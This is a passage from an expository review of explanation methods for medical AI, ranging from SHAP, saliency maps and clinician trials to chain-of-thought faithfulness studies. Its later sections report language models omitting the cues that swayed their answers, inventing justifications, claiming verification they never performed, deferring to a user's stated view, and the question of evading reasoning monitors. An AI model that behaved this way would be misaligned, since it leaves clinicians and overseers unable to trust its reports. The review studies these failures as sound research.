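Suppose the classifier predicts the risk that a cancer will return within a year of surgery, and recommends chemotherapy before surgery if the risk is above 0.50. Finding A is contact between the tumour and a large vein, and finding B is a high level of a tumour marker in the blood. Two invented patients, Mrs. Hale and Mr. Reed, each have both findings. Her tumour is in the pancreas and his is in the bile duct.

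| Findings present | Predicted risk, Mrs. Hale | Predicted risk, Mr. Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.30 |

We calculate Mrs. Hale's credits by starting with neither finding and adding them one at a time. If A comes first, it raises the risk by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. If A comes second, it raises the risk by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, so A gets 0.30. B adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so it gets 0.20. The two credits add up to 0.50, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

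For Mr. Reed, A adds 0.20 or 0.10 and gets 0.15, while B adds 0.10 or nothing and gets 0.05. With p findings, the same rule is

φⱼ = (1 / p!) Σ [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all p! possible orders, S is the set of findings that come before finding j, and v is the prediction with only those findings present. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing a prediction into a sum that has certain desirable properties. One is that the credits add up exactly. Another is that a finding's credit never falls when the model changes so that the finding contributes more.

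Mrs. Hale's risk of 0.60 leads to chemotherapy and Mr. Reed's 0.30 to surgery. In the table, each finding on its own raises the risk by the same amount in both patients, and only the combination counts for less in Mr. Reed's case. But the credit for each finding is 0.15 lower for him, so a doctor who sees only the credits might conclude that the classifier gives each finding less weight in bile-duct cancer. A different classifier, with predictions of 0.25 for A alone, 0.15 for B alone and 0.30 for both, would give Mr. Reed exactly the same credits, even though the effects of the two findings would simply add up.

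Even the full table doesn't show why the classifier treats the combination differently, or whether it should, because three different causes would produce the same numbers. The two findings together may really be less dangerous in bile-duct cancer, which would justify the conflicting recommendations. The training data may instead have included too few bile-duct patients with both findings, or the classifier may have learned a shortcut.

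In practice, most classifiers cannot make a prediction with a finding missing, so the software has to fill the gap, perhaps with values from other patients. If tumours that touch a vein nearly always come with a high marker level, "A without B" describes almost nobody, and the classifier's prediction for such a patient may be meaningless. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the way of filling the gap can change the credits substantially. The number of combinations doubles with every finding, so 20 findings give more than a million. Fast exact methods exist for some models built from decision trees, but for other models the software approximates the credits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the original general-purpose version of SHAP does this by assuming that the features are independent.

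For neural networks that read images, developers often use gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes slightly:

gradientᵢ = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

Here S is the network's score for a diagnosis and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Colouring each pixel by its gradient gives a heatmap, or saliency map. The gradient can miss an important pixel, because a slight change to it makes no difference once the score has levelled off. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline such as a black image, gradually changing it into the real one and adding up the gradients along the way. GradCAM, another common method, uses gradients from a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions instead of single pixels.

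A counterfactual explanation answers the doctor's question most directly. If Mrs. Hale's tumour did not touch the vein, her predicted risk would be 0.20, and if her marker level were normal, it would be 0.30. Either change would switch the recommendation to surgery, so both explanations are correct, and software that reports only one is incomplete. For Mr. Reed, no change to A or B can raise the risk above 0.50, but changing "bile duct" to "pancreas" does. That change fully explains the conflict between the two recommendations.

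A counterfactual describes the classifier, not the disease. A drug that lowered Mrs. Hale's marker level would lower the predicted risk without necessarily affecting the cancer, and *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes. With images, the smallest change that flips the output may also produce a picture unlike any real scan. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025) describes ways to make the changes easier to understand, such as adding or deleting whole patches of the image, or keeping the altered image close to typical training examples.

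### Two answers from the same LLM

When the conflicting recommendations come from an LLM, the output is text, so a researcher first has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability of the token "surgery" after "I would recommend". The researcher can then delete or replace words in the prompt and record how the probability changes.

Suppose the probability of "surgery" is 60%, and two runs on the same prompt recommend different treatments. The probabilities are the same in both runs, so the attribution is the same too. It might help to explain why the decision was close, for example because the vein counted against surgery about as much as the lack of spread counted for it. It can't explain why one run produced "surgery" and the other "chemotherapy". A counterfactual can't explain this either, because it identifies the smallest change to the prompt that would change the answer, and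 here the answer can change without any change to the prompt.

Attribution can be more informative if it also covers the text the model has already written. It might trace "chemotherapy" in one answer to an opening sentence about the vein, and "surgery" in the other to an opening sentence about the absence of spread. The doctor would then know where the two answers diverged, but not why they began differently.

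Wording sensitivity suits these methods better because the two inputs differ. A tester can turn one version of Mrs. Hale's case into the other, one phrase at a time, and note where the advice changes. If the versions differ in ten phrases, there are 1,024 combinations to try. If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the tester would also have to run each combination many times to estimate them. A researcher could run a search this large, but it isn't feasible during a clinic.

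### Does the explanation match the model?

An explanation can look sensible and still have poor faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmaps by replacing a network's learned values with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A network of random values has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should look different from the trained network's. The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM did change. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

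In the Integrated Gradients heatmap, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the signs of the values, which indicate whether each pixel counted for or against the label, soon became unrelated to the original signs. Someone judging the heatmap by eye could easily have missed this change. The researchers also found that some heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model or training data.

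A method that gives the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one cannot help a hospital find out what the trained network has learned. A method that gives different heatmaps passes the test, but this is much weaker evidence of whether it can help. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this time, which suggests that its earlier failure depended partly on the choice of task. The paper concludes that the check may be too weak to show which method is better. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) had already shown that developers can modify a method so that its maps pass.

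Another way to test explanations is to compare several for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods. For a network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that tended to run in opposite directions for at least some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a network that sorted news text by topic. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of their 11 most important words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they rated patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

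Methods can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. For example, a score might equal 0.01 times the patient's age plus 0.2 if the tumour touches a vein. The gradient is 0.01 for age and 0.2 for the vein, so the vein ranks first. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input value. For a 66-year-old whose tumour touches a vein, this gives 0.66 for age and 0.2 for the vein, so age ranks first. The gradient measures how much the score changes with one more year of age or with contact with the vein, while the product measures how much of the total score comes from each.

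Users seldom know which question they need answered. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often met such disagreements. The team also showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. A doctor with less training in statistics is unlikely to do better. The text results come from a much smaller and older kind of network than an LLM. Disagreement may be worse with LLMs, though, because the researchers suspect it grows with the number of features, and a patient's record contains far more words than a sentence of news.

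*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. A hospital that has bought a finished system also can't retrain it.

Some of the trouble would remain even with a perfect explanation method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete across several equally good models. In the earlier example, one classifier relied on tumour size and an equally accurate one relied on contact with a vein. A faithful ranking puts size first for one and contact first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that is the same for both is unfaithful to one of them, and a ranking that declares a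 tie is incomplete. So if a hospital updates its classifier and the explanation for Mrs. Hale changes, the doctor can't conclude that the explanation method is broken. The proof doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking for a single model.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result that applies to single models. It covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a chosen comparison group. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. The question is whether a user can work out from the credits how the model would respond to a change in one feature, for example whether raising Mrs. Hale's marker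 level would raise or lower her predicted risk. For any such test that relies only on the credits, and over all the models a flexible network could represent,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent, both for the least favourable model. A coin flip has 0.5 of each, which also adds up to 1.

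An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose a classifier uses only the marker level, and Mrs. Hale's predicted risk and the average predicted risk across all patients are both 0.30. By completeness, her marker level's credit must be 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. The credit is zero whether the classifier predicts 0.30 for everyone or its predictions climb steeply just above Mrs. Hale's level, even though in the second case a slightly higher level would change her recommendation.

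This worst-case result doesn't mean that SHAP always fails. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods work for linear models, and that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. To check typical cases, they trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to a feature at all. On simple tables of data, gradients and LIME could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the researchers treated single pixels as features, and the results might differ for whole regions.

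They advise defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For two conflicting recommendations, this means changing Mrs. Hale's record into Mr. Reed's one detail at a time and noting when the recommendation flips. If several details interact, the order of the changes matters, so the tester has to try more than one order. But each result is a direct observation of what the model does and doesn't depend on how anyone chose to divide credit among the details.

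### Do explanations help clinicians catch bad advice?

A faithful explanation is useful to a doctor only if it improves decisions. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. An explanation that makes doctors trust all advice more does not achieve this.

The best-known test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023). Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each a cause. They worked through two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard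 model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, which were heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

| AI advice shown | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with explanation | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
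| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could range from slightly increasing the harm to undoing more than half of it. The trial rules out a full recovery, because accuracy with explanations was 4.9 points below the baseline even at the favourable end of its interval.

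The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap revealed this bias by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. An explanation that correctly shows what a model relied on can therefore fail to prevent a misdiagnosis, because the clinician has to recognise that a highlighted bone is a reason to reject the advice. Training might help clinicians do this, and those in the study each saw only three biased predictions.

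*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall to argue that explanations can be counterproductive. The trial doesn't support that argument, because accuracy fell further without explanations. Dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, summarised in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), support it better. Lay people who saw explanations, including some written by an LLM, became more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

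Other trials have found small or uncertain gains. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with heatmaps added, but the gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another experiment, with 118 non-experts, counterfactual images scored higher than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Users who feel they understand a system may still accept its mistakes, so those ratings cannot replace a measure of accuracy. The review classed only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

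Some results are more favourable. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped, but the researchers included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Such a study can show that explanations persuade people, but not that they help people spot errors. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* gives stronger evidence on this point because its AI sometimes gave wrong answers, and lay readers of radiology reports still made more accurate decisions when they had explanations.

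The type of explanation and the reader's experience may explain part of the spread in results. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that Prinster and colleagues found radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image being read than with explanations based on typical examples. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians gained the most, and experts did not gain significantly. None of these experiments gave clinicians two conflicting recommendations and asked which one to distrust, which is the problem Mrs. Hale's doctor faces.

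### The dispute over explaining each patient's result

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people want from them in decisions about individual patients. For example, a heatmap over the lower right lung shows where the network found something, but not whether it responded to fluid, a scar or the edge of a tube. The doctor has to supply the reason, and may come up with a convincing one even when the prediction is wrong. Babic and colleagues, in a similar critique reported in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the result "ersatz understanding".

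Some critics go further and question whether doctors need explanations at all. *“Just” accuracy?* presents and responds to the view of the philosopher London, who points out that doctors often can't explain how a treatment works and reasonably prescribe it because the evidence shows that it does. By the same logic, a hospital should ask for proof that an AI system is accurate. This argument is persuasive for a system that has done well in trials on similar patients. It helps less when the system gives Mrs. Hale and Mr. Reed different advice, because high average accuracy doesn't show which recommendation is wrong, if either is.

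Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that these explanations don't reproduce the model's computation, but argue that they can still improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians who use AI more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a related defence that compares explanations to the ideal gas law, which leaves out most of what real gases do but still explains their behaviour. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also defend explanations but concede that some of the criticism is valid.

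The comparison with the gas law is imperfect because physicists know under which conditions the law fails, such as high pressure, and can avoid using it there. Someone reading a SHAP chart for one patient usually doesn't know whether the approximation is good for that patient, and Bilodeau and colleagues showed that they can't find out from the chart alone. The evidence for the claim about accuracy is also weak. In the *JAMA* trial, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with explanations of the standard model than without them, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

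The defenders have a better case on justification. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, because a patient who loses out has a claim to know how the decision was made. If Mr. Reed were refused a place on a waiting list because his cancer was in the bile duct, he could dispute that reason, but knowing that the system is 90% accurate would give him little to dispute. But the explanation would have to be true of the model, and *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* warns that a persuasive explanation for wrong advice can create unwarranted trust.

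Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the user. A developer who looks at heatmaps for 500 patients and repeatedly finds the bones highlighted has good evidence of a fault, even if some of the maps are inaccurate, and can confirm it by altering the images. A doctor with one patient and one heatmap has no other maps to compare it with and no time to alter the images. For Mrs. Hale and Mr. Reed, the developer could establish that the classifier treats the same two findings differently in the two cancers, but a specialist in those cancers would still have to judge whether it should.

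## Can the system's own stated reasons be relied on?

A doctor can ask an LLM why it recommended surgery for Mrs. Hale, and it will answer in plain sentences. Many models also write out their working, called the chain of thought, before making a recommendation. These stated reasons can expose bad advice, for example when they include a false fact about the patient. But a convincing argument is weak evidence that the advice is right, or that the argument led the model to it.

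Suppose Mrs. Hale's doctor adds "I'm inclined to operate" to the case, and the model recommends surgery, giving as its reasons that the scans show no spread and that she is fit enough for a long operation. This explanation is plausible because both reasons are sensible. But if the model recommends chemotherapy whenever the doctor leaves the remark out, then the remark decided the answer, and the explanation is not faithful because it omits the remark. "I recommend surgery because you seem to want it" would be faithful but not plausible, since no doctor would accept that as a reason.

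### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasons

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual test of faithfulness. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The test counts only the questions on which the model switches to the suggested option. For those, another model judges whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. Zaman and Srivastava used deterministic decoding, so random token choices could not cause the switch.

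Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023, before developers released reasoning models. Hase and Potts (2026) write in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that Turpin and colleagues showed that models interpret the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach what looks like a predetermined conclusion.

Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 39% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8% for a model of the same name and gives three likely reasons for the difference: its cues were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and its judge accepted a wider range of statements as an acknowledgement. Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare. Even at the higher rate, the model did not acknowledge the cue in about a quarter of the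 cases where the cue had changed its answer.

A doctor who sees only the final answer learns even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. The final answer mentioned the hint in the remaining third or so.

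Zaman and Srivastava object to calling every omission unfaithful. A few paragraphs can't describe everything a large network computes, so a missing cue may mean only that the explanation is incomplete. If so, a model that explains itself many times should eventually mention the cue. They collected 128 answers per question from three small models. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the cue was a label in the prompt's code or a pattern of black squares beside the suggested option, extra attempts did little to raise the chance of a mention.

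So incompleteness probably explains some but not all of the omissions. The distinction matters less to Mrs. Hale's doctor, who reads only one explanation. If that explanation leaves out the remark that decided the recommendation, the doctor can't correct for the remark's influence.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Models might explain themselves more faithfully when the prompt contains no artificial cue meant to mislead them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* using pairs of ordinary factual questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. One answer in each pair had to be yes and the other no, so a model that answered no to both contradicted itself, even if it argued well for each answer.

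In one pair of questions, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When they separately asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the model again answered no, this time on the grounds that the two places are on different continents and "south of" has no practical meaning between them. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but they contradict each other. The model answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and to the second 126 times out of 200.

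The team gave 4,834 such pairs to 15 models from six developers and collected ten answers to each question. Models sometimes contradict themselves by chance, so the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. Its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. And it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

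GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful by this definition on 13.49% of the pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Reasoning models did much better, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The researchers estimate that about 2% of their final data is still ambiguous, so the lowest rates are hard to interpret and the higher rates are more reliable. When the team collected 100 answers per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

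More reasoning did not always help. When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate rose slightly. With the smaller budget, the model declined at least once to answer for lack of information on 27.1% of the questions. With the larger one, this fell to 6.5%, and on some of the other questions the model wrote at length and made up reasons to answer yes or no.

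Arcuschin and colleagues believe that the models often lean towards an answer first and then build an argument for it. But word order might instead affect which facts a model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film when the film comes first and another when it comes second, each explanation could still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Inconsistent recall could account for many of the unfaithful pairs, since 52% of them in the typical model involved changed facts alone. In another 18%, the model used the same facts both times but argued differently, which inconsistent recall cannot explain.

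A doctor could try the same check on Mrs. Hale's case by asking the system in one session whether surgery first is better than chemotherapy first, and in another whether chemotherapy first is better than surgery first. Two yeses would contradict each other, but two noes might not, since the treatments could be equally good. The doctor would also have to ask each question several times, because a single contradiction might be ordinary variation between runs.

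The same researchers found explanations that described more work than they showed. In one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every positive whole number n for which an equation has a solution. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer was right, but the model had not proved it. In a separate chat, the same model judged that step invalid. A medical model's explanation could similarly state that all the guidelines were weighed when its working mentions none.

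### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

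Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy first for Mrs. Hale and explains, "Chemotherapy should come first when the tumour touches a large vein; otherwise surgery should." Her doctor predicts what the model will recommend in five related cases, then runs those cases through the model. The model's answers here are invented.

| Change to Mrs. Hale's case | Prediction from the explanation | Model's recommendation |
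|---|---|---|
| Tumour does not touch the vein | Surgery | Surgery |
| Patient is 58 | Chemotherapy | Chemotherapy |
| Same facts in note form | Chemotherapy | Chemotherapy |
| Tumour is in the bile duct | Chemotherapy | Surgery |
| Patient asks about diet after treatment | None possible | Not counted |

The explanation allows four predictions, and three are right, so its precision is 75%. Guessing between two treatments would give 50%. The wrong prediction is useful to the doctor because it shows that the tumour's location affects the model's recommendation and that the explanation left this out.

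An explanation can score well on precision just by being very narrow. "Chemotherapy comes first for a woman of 66 with exactly these scan results" might never lead to a wrong prediction, but it would apply to almost nobody. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality, which is 1 minus the average similarity between the cases that the explanation lets a reader predict.

In their tests, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Explanations written before the answer were not substantially better than those written afterwards. They also found no correlation between an explanation's precision and how correct and logical people judged it to be. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore make the explanations more persuasive without making them better guides to the model's behavior.

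Stated reasons contain some information. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and other LLMs predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Both predicted better with the explanation. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker LLM and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted fairly well without help. Some of the gain may have come from a greater willingness to guess. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker LLM's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below chance, presumably because declining to guess counted as a failure.

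These were general-knowledge questions. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the method to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped users predict a model's summaries, but for medical suggestions they found "significant room for improvement". They suspect that the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A model's reason for recommending one treatment may reveal little about what it knows of another disease.

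### Training models to give the real reason

Hase and Potts used prediction as a training signal. They gave a model questions with and without a cue. A second model read the chain of thought written with the cue and tried to predict the answer the first model would give without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain of thought to state plainly how the cue had influenced it. They then trained the first model to write more like the successful versions and less like the unsuccessful ones.

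On one set of logic questions, the share of cue-influenced answers the second model could identify rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Training on general exam questions also carried over to three question sets the model had not trained on, including one from medical exams. Just telling a model to explain itself faithfully worked much less well.

The training doesn't stop a model from following the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. The trained model wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match her view. A similar statement would be useful to Mrs. Hale's doctor, who could then ask again without mentioning a preference.

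The improvement was much smaller when Hase and Potts trained models on related questions that differed from the original by more than a missing cue. Another LLM wrote these questions, for instance by changing the substance asked about or replacing "most" with "least". Predictions improved by about 2 percentage points, and on two of the four question sets they improved because the model's answers became more predictable, not because its reasons improved. Training on cues did not carry over to these questions either.

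The method also largely failed for cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A score combining detections and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, but from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Medical records contain many reasons against a treatment, and a model trained this way might report the influence of the doctor's preference for surgery but not of a colleague's warning against it.

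### Coherent reasons for wrong answers

Even a faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured how often a model's answer follows from its reasoning and, separately, how often the reasoning is right. The test had 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one correct answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu also wrote a second version of each problem with an added passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request for an explanation, five times each at temperature 0.

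The table covers only the answers for which Akimitsu requested an explanation. An answer counts as coherent if it follows from the reasoning the model wrote. The reasoning counts as correct if it matches the worked solution.

| | Original problem | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Coherent | 85.9% | 84.6% |
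| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |

The irrelevant passage reduced correct reasoning by 12 percentage points but barely affected coherence. With the passage included, at least 38% of the responses were coherent but used reasoning that didn't match the solution. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the argument would have accepted all of these responses.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, so it is worth doing, but it gave no detectable protection against the irrelevant passage. The passage reduced accuracy about as much in models that reason before answering as in models that don't. It also made the reasoning models' answers vary slightly more between runs, while the other models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. In that respect, the reasoning models behaved a little more like System A, whose disagreements can serve as a warning.

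Akimitsu concludes that the models faithfully report reasoning that the passage has led astray. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a made-up justification can also be coherent with the answer. The title also goes beyond the data. The models' difficulty ratings fell by only 0.18 points on a ten-point scale when the passage was present, a difference that could be due to chance. The grading looks more reliable, since a second AI judge agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample.

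A medical study seems at first to show the same thing. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) collected 750 diagnostic explanations from five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 difficult published cases. An LLM turned each explanation into a graph, with points for findings, diagnoses and other items, and lines showing which findings support or count against which diagnosis. Patel then scored how similar the graphs were. Two models' graphs for the same case had an average similarity of 0.488 when both models diagnosed it correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong.

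The two figures are good evidence that the form of an explanation doesn't distinguish a right diagnosis from a wrong one, but not that models reason in the same way in both cases. Nearly all of the similarity score reflects the form of the graphs, such as how often a finding supports a diagnosis. Overlap in the actual findings and diagnoses contributes about 0.3%, and shuffling the labels, which destroys the medical content, still gave a similarity of 0.466.

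Patel's main question was whether a model reasons similarly about similar diseases, as experienced doctors are thought to do. The model's reasoning on two cases from the same disease group had an average similarity of 0.475, compared with 0.472 for two cases from different groups. When Patel counted only medical content, similar cases overlapped more, but the overlap was tiny. That measure is also unreliable, because the content score reached only 0.43 when the LLM converted the same explanation twice. Patel therefore reports finding no detectable pattern but doesn't claim to have proved that none exists. The study also had no doctors explain the same cases for comparison. If the result holds, a hospital that reviews a model's reasoning on one typical pancreatic case can't assume that the model will reason the same way about the next.

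### What stated reasons are still good for

Stated reasons still have some value. Zaman and Srivastava note that Anthropic's 2025 study, despite its low figures, stressed that the chain of thought is useful for spotting unwanted behaviour, while warning against relying on it alone. Arcuschin and colleagues, three of whom work for Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, note that most of the responses they examined were faithful. They expect the chain of thought to remain useful for monitoring as long as developers keep building models in a similar way. A model that reasoned in internal numbers instead of words would leave less text to monitor.

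A model's stated reasons are more likely to be reliable when it can't do the task without writing them down. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitoring when they need the chain of thought. Suppose the doctor asks for a drug dose that depends on Mrs. Hale's weight, her kidney function and two other medicines. A model that has to work this out in steps uses each written result in the next step, so the text is part of the calculation and the doctor can check it line by line. But a choice between surgery and chemotherapy takes one word, and the model may be able to make it without any written reasoning.

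Researchers can test whether a model's answer depended on its written explanation by replacing the explanation with three dots and asking for the answer again. Zaman and Srivastava did this with explanations that had failed to mention a cue. More than 20% of the answers changed in many of their tests, and about 60% changed in one. When an answer changed, the explanation had helped to produce the original answer despite omitting the cue, while the other answers apparently didn't depend on the explanation. The test shows only whether the explanation mattered, so an explanation can pass it and still leave out the main influence on the answer.

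Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for rejecting a bad answer than for confirming a good one. For example, a doctor could see from the 56-year-old heart patient's record that PaLM 2's stated reasons for its advice were false. If a model wrongly says that Mrs. Hale's tumour is clear of the vein and recommends surgery for that reason, her doctor can likewise reject the reasoning at once. If the facts are right and the argument is sound, the doctor learns that there is a good case for surgery, but the model might make an equally good case for chemotherapy on the next run.

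## What does examining the network's internals reveal?

Researchers who can see the numbers inside a network can sometimes find where its computations for two conflicting answers start to differ. They can then change those numbers and check whether the answer changes too. This is better evidence than the model's stated reasons, which may leave out whatever determined the answer. But most findings concern small parts of small models, and a mechanism found on one set of questions may not explain the model's answers to a closely related set.

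### What a probe can detect

When an LLM processes Mrs. Hale's case, it turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer calculates new numbers and adds them to the existing ones, and the software computes the scores for the next token from the final result. These numbers, called activations, change with every case, unlike the values the network learned in training. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a note of 500 tokens produces about 50 million of them.

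A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. To find out whether layer 15 holds information about contact between the tumour and a vein, the researcher runs several hundred cases through the model, records the activations h at that layer, and fits

P(contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

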